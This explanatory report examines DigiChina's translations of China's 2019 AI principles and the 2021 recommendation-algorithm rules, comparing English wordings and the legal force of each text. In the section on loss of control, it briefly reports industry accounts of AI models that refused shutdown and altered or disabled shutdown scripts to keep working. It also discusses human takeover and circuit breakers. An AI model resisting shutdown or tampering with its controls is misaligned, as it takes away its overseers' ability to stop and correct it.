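# DigiChina's translations and analysis of Chinese AI principles and algorithm rules, 2019–2021

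## What DigiChina is and which documents it covered

DigiChina is a project that translates Chinese technology policy documents into English and publishes specialists' commentary on them. A loose group of scholars and analysts started it in 2017 and soon brought it to New America, a think tank in Washington. Stanford University joined as a partner in June 2019 and is now its only host. The project covers Chinese digital policy broadly, including cybersecurity law, data governance and the drive for technological independence, and it has covered artificial intelligence since its first weeks.

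DigiChina's work on AI principles and algorithm rules centers on five Chinese documents. Three, all from the early summer of 2019, set out principles for developing AI responsibly. The other two are the draft and final versions of a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which select the videos, posts, products or delivery jobs that appear on a user's screen. The five documents differ greatly in legal force. DigiChina seems to have translated four of them.

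### People, money and the 2017 plan

Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief, described its beginnings in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. The founders, who worked at think tanks, consultancies and universities, began informally and then approached New America. Webster complained that people in Washington often say Chinese technology policy is all secret, when a good deal of it is public for anyone who reads Chinese.

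Webster was at Yale Law School's China centre at the time. Rogier Creemers, who teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands, cofounded DigiChina. Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was among its first translators. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked on its coverage of the algorithm rules in 2021.

One of DigiChina's first large projects was translating the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Elsa Kania had translated the whole text into English by 1 August (*Full Translation*, 2017). DigiChina later described it in a press release as the first complete English translation.

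The AIDP sets goals in three steps. China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced in the world by 2020, and some of it was to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 the country was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also includes a timetable for governance. The State Council wanted initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it wanted the first AI laws and regulations and the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems, and by 2030 a more comprehensive version of all of these. The principles of 2019 and the algorithm rules of 2021 both fall within that timetable, though this does not show that the plan caused either.

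According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, the four translators disagreed about the plan's significance, so they split up and published three different views of it. Since then, the project has mostly continued to publish a common text that anyone can use, along with signed opinions.

Volunteers did much of the early translating. By June 2018, twelve scholars from ten organizations had contributed. That month the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave the project $250,000. Hwang, the initiative's director, explained the grant in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, writing that international discussion of the subject often took place "in a vacuum", without the primary sources.

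A year later, on 6 June 2019, New America (2019) announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance, which opened the same day. The Leiden Asia Centre remained a partner. A Ford Foundation grant then funded two years of work, by which time the project had more than 40 contributors and 80 publications. DigiChina still lists Ford as its major funder.

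### How a post was built

A typical post has a short introduction to the issuing body, a link to the Chinese original or a copy of it, and the full translation. The translators sign their work, and an editor reviews it. In *Translation*, for instance, Triolo and Kania translated an industry ministry plan of December 2017, and Webster edited their work. The post links to the ministry's notice and to the plan itself.

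The 2019 translations have introductions that explain who issued each document. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles, eight principles from a government-appointed expert committee, opens by explaining who set up the committee, names its seven members, and places the text among other Chinese statements from the same weeks. Its companion, New America's *Translation* (2019) of an industry alliance's Joint Pledge, similarly describes the alliance and its ties to a ministry.

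Neither introduction appears in the Stanford copies, where DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the principles and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge begin almost immediately with the translated text. According to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), DigiChina has published new work only at Stanford since March 2021. The older work followed in October of that year, and the editors revise only the Stanford version. Readers therefore need the New America page for the background and the Stanford page for the current wording.

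By 2021 the format had changed somewhat. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the draft algorithm rules has a one-sentence introduction and reproduces the whole Chinese text under the English, so readers can check the translation article by article. The commentary moved to a separate page, DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), which came out the same day as the draft. In it, Toner, Creemers and Triolo each gave their own reading.

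*Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English version of the final rules, revised from the translation of the draft. Creemers made the revisions, and Webster added a list of the main changes. The page also links to another translation, by the website China Law Translate, and has a dated correction because the first version said the rules took effect in 2021 instead of 2022.

### Five documents, four kinds of force

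| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | DigiChina's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | 25 May 2019 (28 May in some sources) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), with universities, research institutes and an industry league | None: a voluntary initiative | Citation and analysis; no known translation |
| Joint Pledge | 31 May 2019 | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) | None: draft of a voluntary industry pledge | Full translation with introduction, 17 June 2019 |
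| Governance Principles | 17 June 2019 | Expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology | None: expert guidance | Full translation with introduction, same day |
| Draft rules | 27 August 2021 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | None yet: draft for comment until 26 September | Full translation and separate commentary, same day |
| Final rules | 31 December 2021; in force 1 March 2022 | CAC and three government departments | Binding departmental rule | Revised translation with list of changes, 10 January 2022 |

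Principles written by experts are not legally binding, even when a ministry backs them. The science ministry set up its expert committee in early 2019 to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation. (New America gives the month as March; Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February.) Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, chaired it. Four of the other six members came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two came from companies, the retailer JD.com and the face-recognition firm Megvii. The committee was an advisory body, though Liu's description of it as "the AI branch of the Chinese government" suggests an agency with powers.

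Xue's account of the results fits that description. A year later, he said that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles, and that firms needed to be more proactive, above all on privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). The principles gave the committee no way to compel firms to act.

An industry pledge could in theory go further, since companies that sign it make a public promise. The AIIA was well placed to collect signatures. A group of institutions led by a research academy of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched it in 2017, and by 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its vice-chairs. New America describes the alliance as "pseudo-official" in its introduction.

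The text of 31 May 2019 was a draft, open for comment until 30 June, and it was unclear whether all the members would sign a final version. Signatories would have promised to obey the law, which already bound them, and to accept "society's supervision". The draft has no penalties or complaints procedure, and it leaves interpretation to the alliance.

A draft regulation has no legal force either, but it is a formal step towards a binding one. Chinese agencies must publish most proposed rules and take written comments, generally for at least 30 days, according to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). CAC, the internet regulator, allowed exactly 30 days. The draft changed before it was finalized, so DigiChina's translation and commentary of August 2021 show what CAC proposed and do not always match the law now in force. Before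 the final version appeared, nine agencies also issued a broader policy paper on governing algorithms, which Tai and Creemers (2021) translated into English that October in *Translation*.

The final version is a departmental rule. According to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014), departments under the State Council make such rules, and their heads sign the orders that issue them. The State Council makes the higher-ranking "administrative regulations", which the premier signs. Both have the force of law. The heads of four bodies signed the algorithm rules as Order No. 9: CAC, the national market regulator, the police ministry and the industry ministry whose academy had led the launch of the AIIA. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, still includes the rules in the current framework.

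Under the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)*, a department's rules may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision. Article 1 of the algorithm rules therefore cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their basis.

Fines are also limited. Creemers noted in the August 2021 commentary that since 1996 ministries had been unable to fine businesses more than 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for breaking ministry-level rules, and the draft set its maximum fine at that amount. The final rules raise the maximum to 100,000 yuan, still very little for a large platform. But where a higher law has its own penalty, that penalty applies instead, and it can be much larger. CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion for violations of laws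 including the Personal Information Protection Law.

CAC fits awkwardly into this scheme. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* describes it as a single agency with two nameplates, one for the government's State Internet Information Office and one for the office of a Communist Party commission. It signed Order No. 9 under the government name. In a later analysis, however, DigiChina argues that CAC answers to the Party and not to the State Council, and so is technically not an administrative organ, even though laws and State Council regulations give it powers and it has written many of China's internet rules. A company may therefore have no clear way to sue CAC over a decision, though it still has to comply with the rules.

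### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi, head of BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, led the drafting of the fifteen Beijing AI Principles. The science ministry and the Beijing city government had established BAAI in November 2018, with backing from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. Zeng and BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, also sat on Xue Lan's expert committee, which may help explain why the Beijing principles and the committee's own share so many themes.

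DigiChina cited and analysed the Beijing AI Principles but does not appear to have translated them. The New America introduction of 17 June 2019 mentions the principles and the Joint Pledge, but indicates a DigiChina translation only for the pledge. DigiChina's analysis came in *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an article by Thomas Lehmann that profiles BAAI and treats the principles as a possible guide to later regulation.

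A translation would have been partly redundant because the drafters' side published its own English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. DigiChina's translators chose the English wording of the Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles, while the wording of the Beijing AI Principles came from people close to the drafting who were writing for foreign readers. Differences between the English texts therefore may not reflect differences between the Chinese ones.

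The sources also differ on the release date. New America's introduction and a journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), give 28 May 2019, while the drafters' page gives 25 May. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Xinhua's 26 May report, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), dates the unveiling to Saturday, the 25th. Perhaps BAAI posted the text online on 28 May.

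### The special reports and recent work

Lehmann's article is part of *AI Policy and China: Realities of State-Led Development*, the first of DigiChina's two special reports on Chinese AI policy. The report, published in October 2019, has contributions from 14 specialists on topics including chip dependence, local industrial policy and disability access. DigiChina began publishing the second report, *AI Policy and China II: Ethics, Governance, and Strategy*, article by article in February 2020. On the report's page, DigiChina lists only two articles, published ten months apart, and promises a complete PDF. One article is about labour and automation and the other is about technological self-reliance, so neither is mainly about ethics, the first topic in the report's title.

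In February 2025 DigiChina published a piece on China's new AI safety institute, and in May it published eight specialists' readings of Xi Jinping's message on AI to the Politburo. Webster told Hendrix in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025) that translation had become "a little less important" to the project, which now publishes periodic in-depth reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows.

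## What the 2019 principles say and how they were translated

The three Chinese documents of 2019 closely resemble each other. All call for AI that serves people, treats them fairly, protects their privacy and stays under control. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, noted that the Governance Principles share much with the two earlier texts. The documents differ mainly in how specific they are, especially about losing control of a system. Some apparent differences exist only in the English translations.

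### The eight Governance Principles

The expert committee addressed its principles to everyone involved in developing AI. It had first collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and asked for outside opinions, according to the notice introducing the Chinese text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The headings below follow DigiChina's translation on the New America site.

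1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony". Developers should safeguard "societal security" and respect "human rights".
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage, from collecting data to using the product.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should help the environment, upgrade industry, narrow regional gaps and reach disadvantaged people, without data or platform monopolies.
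4. **Respect privacy.** Personal information needs clear limits and standards, and people should be able to withdraw their authorization.
5. **Secure/safe and controllable.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually auditable and traceable.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and others should obey the law, and an accountability mechanism should clarify who is responsible for what.
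7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should work towards common norms, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices".
8. **Agile governance.** Those who govern AI should find and resolve risks while promoting innovation, and should keep studying the risks of more advanced AI.

Most of this is very general. The committee set no thresholds or deadlines and often used soft wording such as "gradually achieve" and "strive to". Principle III reads more like industrial policy than ethics. Principle VII supports international norms but leaves each government considerable room to follow its own approach.

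Nesta singled out the theme of harmony between people and machines as unusual in a field where most principles put humans at the centre. The Beijing AI Principles include a similar idea, called "Optimizing Symbiosis". By contrast, the first article of the Joint Pledge is headed "Human-oriented", and signatories would promise to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position".

### Control, fairness and responsibility compared

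On control, the committee and the Beijing drafters mostly list qualities that a system should have, such as reliability and robustness. The AIIA's draft sets out more actions for companies to take. In the translation that New America published, signatories would evaluate a system's risks, keep it controllable throughout its life and make sure that people can take it over. Under Article 6, they would also promise to be able to describe, monitor and reproduce how it reaches decisions. This would be hard to do with large neural networks, whose developers often cannot explain a particular output.

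The pledge is also the most concrete on fairness. Article 9 lists race, gender, nationality, age and religious belief as grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate, and it calls for continual testing, comprehensive training data and a more diverse workforce. The committee's Principle II names stages of development but no groups of people. The Beijing principles call only for systems that are "as fair as possible".

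On privacy, the committee refers to an individual's right to know and right to choose. The AIIA's draft uses the more legalistic phrase "legality, legitimacy, and necessity" and calls for extra protection for minors. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for informed consent to a system's effects on people's "rights and interests", not just to the use of their data.

The texts differ most on responsibility. The Beijing principles put the burden on researchers and developers, who should consider the consequences of their products and act to reduce the risks, while users need enough knowledge to operate a system properly. The committee divides responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries. This could leave nobody in particular to answer for a harm, a problem the committee left to a future accountability mechanism. Article 8 of the pledge goes further. It would have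 companies set out rights and obligations at each stage, so that they could quickly identify the responsible party, and develop insurance to spread the remaining risk.

### Future AI and loss of control

Each text has a clause that bears on more powerful AI or on losing control of a system.

| Text | Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, "Long-term Planning" | Research on the risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" | Study and "strategic designs" for future systems |
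| Governance Principles, Principle VIII | "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" | Study, with no kind of system named |
| Joint Pledge, Article 5 | Systems that can be "supervised and promptly taken over by humans" | A working capability in systems that companies build now |

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. Only the Beijing drafters use either term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi, who led them, later told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The expert committee's clause has the same purpose as the Beijing one but is vaguer, perhaps because Zeng was only one of the committee's seven members.

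Article 5 of the pledge is stricter, but its drafters may not have had superintelligence in mind. They wanted to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control", and an emergency stop on a factory robot would arguably meet that aim. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writers had no established definition of the Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, as applied to AI. In general use, it can mean that something no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it.

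A promise to take over a system is much harder to keep if the system resists. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, cited industry reports that individual models had refused to shut down and had changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. An ordinary off switch would not satisfy Article 5 for such a model.

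In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dates the first hint of such concerns in Chinese policy to September 2021, when the same expert committee called for AI to stay "always under human control". That date seems right for the idea of human control, but the committee's interest in more advanced systems goes back at least to Principle VIII, two years earlier.

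In the Chinese text, "future" (未来) describes the AI, so the clause concerns the risks of more advanced systems that do not exist yet. DigiChina's translation slightly obscures this by making "future" describe the risks, which could then come from today's systems as they improve. The official English, "higher level of AI in the future", is clumsy but closer to the Chinese.

### Two English versions of one text

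The official English version appeared on a *China Daily* government site on the day of the release, as the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It reads more smoothly than DigiChina's translation, but it departs from the Chinese in several places where DigiChina's does not.

| Chinese | DigiChina | Official English |
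|---|---|---|
| 开放有序竞争 | "open and orderly competition" | "open and fair competition" |
| 创新发展、有序发展 | "innovative and orderly development" | "innovative and healthy development" |
| 消除偏见和歧视 | "eliminate bias and discrimination" | eliminate them "as much as possible" |
| 经济、社会及生态可持续发展 | "economically, socially, and ecologically sustainable development" | support for "the UN sustainable development goals" |
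| 人类知情权 | "the human right to know" | users and other stakeholders "should be informed" |

The official English translation twice omits the word "orderly" (有序), which suggests a market under official supervision, and adds a reference to the United Nations that is not in the Chinese sentence. These changes look like editing for foreign readers, though they may only reflect a freer translator. The committee's wording in the official English is somewhat closer to international language than in the Chinese, and less firm about discrimination.

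DigiChina's translation was not always the more literal one, however. Principle I makes AI development conditional on 尊重人类权益, which both English versions translate as "respecting human rights". The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权, but the committee wrote 人类权益, which means the rights and interests of humankind. Both versions translate the same word, 权益, as "rights and interests" in Principle II, where it applies to stakeholders.

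The translation can be checked against the principles for international AI governance that China proposed in October 2023. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats the phrase from Principle I exactly, along with the preceding words about social security. In the ministry's English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, the phrase is "respecting the rights and interests of humanity".

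Human rights belong to each person, who can claim them against a government. The rights and interests of humanity belong to people collectively, so a government could more easily say it was protecting them while restricting an individual. Principle I is therefore weak evidence that the committee endorsed human rights in the usual sense. But the committee itself used "human rights" in English, so DigiChina did not add a commitment that Chinese officials had avoided making to foreigners. A note giving the Chinese term would have let readers judge for themselves.

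### Safety, security and anquan

Anquan (安全) is harder to translate because no single English word covers all its meanings. Safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security means protection from attackers or, in politics, from threats to the state. Anquan covers both, and can also refer to keeping forbidden content off the internet.

DigiChina's heading for Principle V is "Secure/safe and controllable", while the official one is "Safety and Controllability". The introduction to the Joint Pledge gives part of the reason for the slash. It prints the Chinese phrase, 安全可控, and links it to "broader trends in Chinese digital governance". This was already a stock phrase, and in AI policy it had mostly referred to security. Sheehan writes that when Party leaders spoke of AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested national security and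 sovereign control over the technology. DigiChina needed both words to convey that history and the principle's concern with reliable systems.

The same history probably explains DigiChina's choice in 2018, when Xi Jinping used a version of the phrase at a Politburo study session on AI and DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable". But DigiChina did not always use "secure". Its June 2018 translation of a white paper on AI standards, on the New America project's site, had the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues".

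Webster returned to the 2018 wording in an editor's note to DigiChina's May 2025 *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's second AI study session. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, had quoted the 2018 phrase as "safe, reliable, and controllable" to show that Chinese leaders had mentioned AI safety before. Webster pointed out that the first word could also be "secure", as DigiChina had once translated it. He added that the right translation is "challenging, rarely perfect, and varies by context". Wagner and Zhou's point depends on that word. If Xi meant "safe", AI safety has been on the leadership's agenda since 2018, but if he meant "secure", he may have been talking about dependence on foreign technology.

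Chinese institutions also differ on how to translate anquan into English. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, drawing on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the aim of the 2019 principles as "secure, controllable and reliable" AI. The foreign ministry also used "secure" in the 2023 initiative. The bilingual cover of TC260's 2026 framework translates anquan as "safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

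In one sentence of Principle V, the committee asks for close attention to the anquan of AI systems, better robustness and resistance to interference, and the ability to carry out anquan assessments.

If anquan means safety, the sentence is about systems that fail on their own. A robust system is then one that copes with unusual inputs or a noisy sensor, and an assessor tests whether it might hurt someone. If anquan means security, the danger comes from people who attack or misuse the system. Robustness is then a defence against them, and an assessor might look for weak points or for ways the system could threaten public order.

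The Chinese sentence supports both readings, but DigiChina's translation only partly shows this. It translates the same Chinese word first as "safety/security" and then, a few words later, as "security" in "security assessment", which makes the assessment's purpose seem narrower. It also translates 抗干扰性 (resistance to interference) as "tamper-resistance", which implies that a person causes the interference. The official version uses "safety" throughout the sentence and so loses the security reading. DigiChina's "safety/security" is the better translation, and it should have been used in both places.

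### The dispute over "AI safety"

By 2024 the argument over anquan had become one about Chinese policy. If officials used the word to mean the dangers of very powerful AI, China and Western governments had a problem in common, but if they mostly meant censorship and political stability, the shared vocabulary was misleading.

Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Party had mostly used the word for ideological security, political stability and control of content, but had begun to use it in ways closer to Western usage. His best evidence was a Party decision of July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appears near passages on food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is covered in a different section, so content was unlikely to be the concern. Official commentary afterwards was mixed. One explainer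 mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* referred to the safety of large models.

Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, found a similar shift among companies. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organized by the AIIA. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared them with the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul that May. Both sets include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and more openness about what models can do. But the Seoul signatories also promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and decide what to do if a model crossed them. Singer noted that the Chinese text lacked that focus.

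In July 2025 Alex Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan the year before, responded to both of them for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. Colville pointed to a national standard for generative AI services that took effect that November. It requires developers to guard against 31 main risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

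Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard, and Colville concluded that it was probably a fair guide to what they meant by safety in their pledge. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a company can help write censorship rules and still worry about other dangers. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two of them named none. The answers show how political limits affect the models, but they are little evidence of whether the companies also test for catastrophic risks.

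The standard covers more than political content. CSET (2025), the Georgetown centre where Toner works, noted that an earlier version also covered algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright, but agreed that the standards mainly addressed content the Party objects to.

Colville's view and that of Sheehan and Singer are closer than they seem. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) acknowledged that China's binding AI rules had been driven mainly by control of political content and probably would be in future. Their evidence for change was the non-binding second edition of TC260's framework, from September 2025. It covers the risk of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control, for which it suggests "circuit breakers". Colville was right about what companies had to do in 2025, but officials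 had started to plan for more, as Sheehan and Singer said.

Some of that planning has since moved closer to regulation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes early rules that protected existing information controls, followed by strict rules for companion chatbots and the first safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), under guidelines on agents from May 2026, developers are to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, which is close to what the AIIA proposed in Article 5 seven years earlier.

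Political security remains prominent, however. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen put political security first, and SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asked whose control Xi meant when he called for "human control" of AI. The third edition of TC260's framework came out the day after Chen's essay became public. Its guiding principle still includes 安全可控, the heading of Principle V (Xinhua, 2026, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*). TC260 now lists dangers to national security and to human survival in the same sentence, under the heading of anquan.

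## What the 2021 draft algorithm rules required

In the draft of 27 August 2021, CAC took up themes that also appear in the 2019 principles, such as fairness and transparency, and wrote them as duties for companies. The draft covers any company that uses "algorithmic recommendation" to provide internet information services in mainland China. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), defines the term by five types of technique:

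- generating or synthesizing content, such as computer-made video
- personalizing, as in a feed of videos chosen for one user
- ranking and selecting, as in a list of trending topics
- filtering search results
- dispatching and decision-making, as when a platform assigns orders to delivery riders

The list ends with "other such" technologies, so CAC could add to it. The list is also broader than "recommendation" suggests, because it includes text generators and job dispatch. China Law Translate's English version, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*, uses "sequence refinement" for ranking and "schedule decision-making" for dispatching. DigiChina's wording is easier to connect with trending lists and delivery orders.

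### Content and addiction

Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for upbeat, politically acceptable material. Article 11 requires them to do this in the most visible places, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene manually.

On Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, for example, media organizations were the source of 96% of the social and current-affairs topics on the trending list in 2024, its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said in March 2025. Weibo also gives extra weight to original posts that the media have labelled, according to *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025).

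Article 9 requires companies to delete unlawful information, keep a record and report it to CAC. A separate set of content rules governs "harmful" information. Companies must also label synthetic content before it spreads further. Article 10 bars them from using unlawful or harmful keywords as user tags and from creating "discriminatory or biased" tags.

Article 13 bans fake accounts and fake likes. It also forbids companies from burying information or manipulating trending lists to favour their own products, influence public opinion or avoid supervision. Together with Article 11, this means companies must intervene in trending lists for official purposes but may not do so for their own. In September 2021 The Diplomat objected that new topics can become influential without manipulation, and that this is hard to control through binding law.

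Article 8 bans models that lead users into addiction or "high-value consumption". In the DigiChina commentary, Toner asked how this could apply to Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart of TikTok, whose algorithm serves one short video after another to keep people on the app. CAC gave no measure of addiction, such as hours of use per day, so whether the app's basic design breaks the rule could depend on how strict the official is. The Chinese verb, 诱导, means to entice or induce, which is stronger than DigiChina's "leading", so ByteDance could argue that people simply like the videos.

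### Users, minors, workers and shoppers

Under Article 14, companies must tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms, and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and workings. Article 15 gives users three kinds of control:

- **An off switch.** Companies must offer either recommendations that ignore a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off.
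- **Tags.** Users can choose, revise or delete the tags that a service uses to make recommendations.
- **Explanation.** Users who believe an algorithm has had a major influence on their rights and interests can demand an explanation and a remedy.

Toner doubted that the tag right would give people much control. A tag might record that someone likes football, but Douyin also uses data on which videos people watch and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click. Toner thought these signals were at least as important, and could not see how Douyin would display them concisely. TikTok already let users download their data, but the download was a giant spreadsheet of video IDs and watch times.

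Later evidence supports Toner on this point. Douyin explained its algorithm in 2025, and Pandaily reported that the algorithm barely relies on manual tags for videos or users. Instead, neural networks use a person's past behaviour to predict what they will engage with. TikTok's feed also depends heavily on implicit signals such as watch time, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Some users complain that it keeps showing them videos they have marked as uninteresting.

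On explanation, Toner objected that the technology was immature. Europeans had argued for years over a "right to explanation" under their data protection law, the GDPR, without settling the matter. The Diplomat added that feeds change constantly, so nobody can reproduce many individual recommendations afterwards. Still, an explanation need not retrace every calculation. A company could, for example, tell a video maker which rule had reduced their audience.

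Toner concluded that the only real option on an app like Douyin would probably be to turn off personalization entirely, and found it hard to imagine many people doing so.

Articles 16 to 18 protect particular groups. Companies must offer minors suitable modes and content. They may not use algorithms to get minors addicted to the internet, or show them videos that could encourage them to imitate dangerous behavior.

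Article 17 concerns people who get their work through a platform. In 2020 a viral magazine article described how delivery algorithms endangered riders through the routes and delivery times they set. The public outcry led to provisions on worker scheduling within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). DigiChina's translation lists algorithms for "platform sign-on and allocation" and "rewards", but the Chinese terms are 订单分配 (allocation of orders) and 奖惩 (rewards and penalties). The missing penalties matter because riders can lose pay for late deliveries.

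Article 18 bans unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a shopper's habits and preferences. Triolo explained in the DigiChina commentary that platforms had charged more to returning customers, owners of expensive phones and people whose purchases suggested a large budget.

### How Douyin would file

Articles 19 to 24 deal with supervision. CAC would grade services by criteria such as their political influence, number of users and the sensitivity of their data. Only those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" would have to file. The draft does not define these phrases, but CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments use the same test and list short video among the services covered. Douyin would therefore have to file, as follows:

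1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public.
2. CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, it registers the service, issues a number and publishes the entry. If they are not, it refuses and explains why.
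3. Douyin displays the number prominently, with a link to the public entry. It has five working days to report any change in the filed details.

Douyin would also need a security assessment under existing state rules. It would have to keep logs for at least six months and give inspectors technical help. Formally, the filing is a registration rather than a licence, because the service is already running and officials check only that the papers are complete.

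If Douyin failed to file or gave false information, officials would first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refused, or the case was serious, they would suspend "information updates" and fine it 5,000 to 30,000 yuan (at most about $4,600). The same maximum fine applied to violations of the ban on addictive algorithms and of users' rights over their tags.

The suspension would hurt ByteDance far more than the fine, because a video app that cannot add new videos would soon lose its audience. The draft set no fine of its own for breaches of the duties on the off switch, explanations, minors, workers and shoppers, and referred to other laws instead.

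### What changed in the final rules

The first five rows below come from Webster's list of changes in Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The other rows come from comparing the two versions.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | CAC leads alone | CAC coordinates; industry, police and market regulators take part |
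| News | No separate article | Licence required; no generated fake news |
| Discriminatory tags | Banned | Ban removed |
| Older users | No separate article | Services must suit their needs and help prevent fraud |
| Competition | Part of Article 13 | Separate article, which also covers monopolistic acts |
| Tag right | Choose, revise or delete | Choose or delete |
| Explanation | Users can demand one, with a remedy | Companies must explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
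| Article 12, on varied feeds and clear ranking rules | Required | Encouraged |
| Ethics review | Not mentioned | Required |
| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |

The most surprising change is that CAC removed the ban on discriminatory tags. The ban would have made part of Principle II of the 2019 Governance Principles binding, which called for eliminating bias and discrimination at every stage of development. Unfair pricing remained banned, but a company that tagged users in a discriminatory way for other purposes would no longer break Article 10.

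The change to the right to explanation seems more important than the loss of "revise", because the final text no longer states that users themselves can demand an explanation. If Toner was right that tags have little influence on a feed, editing them would not have given users much control.

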